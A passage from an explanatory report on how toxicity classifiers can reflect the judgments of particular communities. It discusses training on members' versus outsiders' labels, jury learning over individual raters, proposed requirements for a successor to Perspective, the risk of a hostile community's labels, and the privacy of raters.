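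Suvarna and colleagues conclude that members' labels are better for training, but outsiders' labels alone account for 8 of the 10.9 points gained, so most of the improvement came from learning this type of text and the rating task. The difference between members' labels and the mixed majority is only two items out of 669. Results for single groups are even less certain, since each is based on 66 to 107 items. For posts about Black people, o4-mini scored higher than the trained model, again by only two items.

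This makes members' labels more important for testing than for training. Outsiders' labels may be enough to train a classifier for most of the task, but only members' labels can be used to measure how often its output still differs from members' judgments.

The training helped less on other datasets. F1 rose by about four points on two of them and by about two points on a third, HateModerate, which tests whether a model follows Facebook's rules. The posts and conversations in *ModelCitizens* are machine-written and all its raters live in the United States, so the gain on a real forum could be larger or smaller.

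A community without thousands of labels of its own can add labelled data from elsewhere. Shahi and Majchrzak cite earlier work in which a classifier for YouTube comments improved when its training data included other datasets with similar definitions and content. Outside data can also work better than local data. Yin and Zubiaga describe a BERT model trained on one dataset that did better on a second dataset than a BERT model trained on the second. The researchers credited the first dataset's careful labelling and larger number of examples.

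#### Models of individual raters

Training on majority labels removes the minority's judgement from the data. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) kept it by predicting how each rater would judge a new comment. Their model combines numerical representations of the comment, the rater and the rater's groups, much as a film service predicts how a customer would rate a film. They trained it on 107,620 comments that participants in Kumar and colleagues' survey had rated from 0 to 4.

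To judge a comment, the moderator first decides who should sit on a jury of 12, for example six women and six men. The program picks 12 matching raters, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and uses the median of the averages, so a few unusual juries have little influence. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision, so the moderator can see how much the decision depends on the choice of jurors.

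A standard classifier's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average, and the jury model's differed by 0.61. The difference shrank most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. When 16 moderators from Discord and Reddit chose juries for an imaginary platform, their juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that raters disagreed about more than usual. The moderators didn't review the changed decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that a real community would prefer them.

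The method depends on information about individual raters. A version given only their groups had an error of 0.81, closer to the standard classifier's error than to the full model's. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Beyond Demographics*, where they trained a language model on five datasets. Giving the model the rater's identity helped far more than giving it the rater's age, gender, race and education. Neither helped for raters who had not appeared in training.

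A jury can therefore represent only people who have already rated texts. A developer can't take a model trained on American crowd workers, give it the demographics of a Nigerian forum and expect Nigerian judgements. Members of the forum would have to rate texts themselves. Gordon and colleagues' raters each labelled at least 20 comments, but the model learned from more than half a million ratings in total. Nobody knows how well it would work with a few dozen local raters and far less data.

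#### Added context

When the text alone doesn't determine the right label, a classifier needs context, and neither further training nor a new policy for a guard model can replace it. Jigsaw's researchers found that including the conversation didn't make classifiers more accurate, but Suvarna and colleagues cite later studies of hate speech in which it did. In their own test, existing models were less accurate on the examples with conversations than on the whole test, while the model trained with such examples stayed at about 75%. So adding the previous message to an old classifier's input without retraining it may make it less accurate.

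### What a successor to Perspective would need

Local tests are easier to repeat if the classifier stays the same and its developers document how they built it. Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor to Perspective, five technical and five about governance.

| Requirement | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version of the model and data for every result |
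| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops being valid |
| Contextuality | Input about the speaker, the target and earlier messages, and a warning if it is missing |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how much people agree, not the model's confidence |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and published results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source software, free of any single vendor and separate from the systems it evaluates |
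| Transparency | Model weights, training data and rating instructions that outsiders can audit |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity developed with affected communities, with their disagreements on record |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with published findings and corrections |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions, so that the tool survives if one leaves |

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no current classifier meets both of the first two requirements. They point to examples from other fields that could be followed. The developers of EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, change a task's version number whenever an edit would make new results not comparable with earlier ones. Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for building benchmarks, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. Hartmann and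 colleagues want three academic associations to set up a permanent working group that could similarly take over retired tools.

They have neither built a successor nor estimated its cost. Meeting the requirement for fixed versions is mostly a matter of good habits, and would have prevented the confusion over RealToxicityPrompts. Agreeing on a definition with many communities is much harder, which may be why Hartmann and colleagues prefer several specialised tools to one general toxicity score.

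The uncertainty requirement also doesn't specify whose agreement the score should reflect. Even if only 30% of all raters find a post toxic, nearly all members of the group it mentions may find it toxic. With a good successor, local tests would take less work and be easier to interpret, but communities would still need to run them.

### What if the community is hostile?

Local labels can also teach a classifier a community's prejudices. On a forum devoted to contempt for women, members might label contempt as harmless and complaints about it as toxic. Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist model, but argue that jury learning at least makes the choice of jurors explicit. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries so that others can object. Publication does little good if the people who run the forum share its prejudices. Gordon and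 colleagues also worry that a platform could use a jury to avoid responsibility for its own decisions.

A better safeguard is to collect labels from two panels, one of forum members and one of people the forum talks about. If both panels find a text harmless, the classifier should permit it, even if it is full of swearwords. If members accept a text that the other panel finds hateful, the platform has to decide, and it can apply a site-wide minimum standard that no community may lower. That standard could start from the norms that nearly all subreddits seem to share.

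The danger is greater for language models than for forums, because a forum's moderation mostly affects people who chose to join, while anyone may use a model trained on that forum's standards. Developers therefore have good reason to use a hostile community's labels to understand its language, but not to use them as a filter or reward.

### The privacy of speakers and raters

Measuring errors by group requires knowing who belongs to each group, and adding context may require storing who wrote to whom. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements would increase the amount of personal data about authors, targets and raters, many of whom would suffer most from a leak. In some countries, a leaked record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to their arrest.

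Testing a classifier requires much less identity data than running one that uses identity every time it scores a text. A few hundred people can consent to label texts or contribute posts, and the developer can publish only error rates for groups large enough that individuals can't be identified. The classifier can then use the conversation as context without guessing anyone's race or sexuality. It will still misjudge some reclaimed slurs, but the developer won't have to build a register of minorities to protect them from moderation errors.

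Models of individual raters make privacy harder to protect, because they depend on linking many judgements to one person. Removing names may not be enough. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details improved predictions mainly for raters with a unique combination of them, which in effect served as an ID. Gordon and colleagues suggest telling raters about this risk before they take part, and using differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. The noise would probably hide the most about people with rare combinations of traits, whose judgements these models are meant to preserve.
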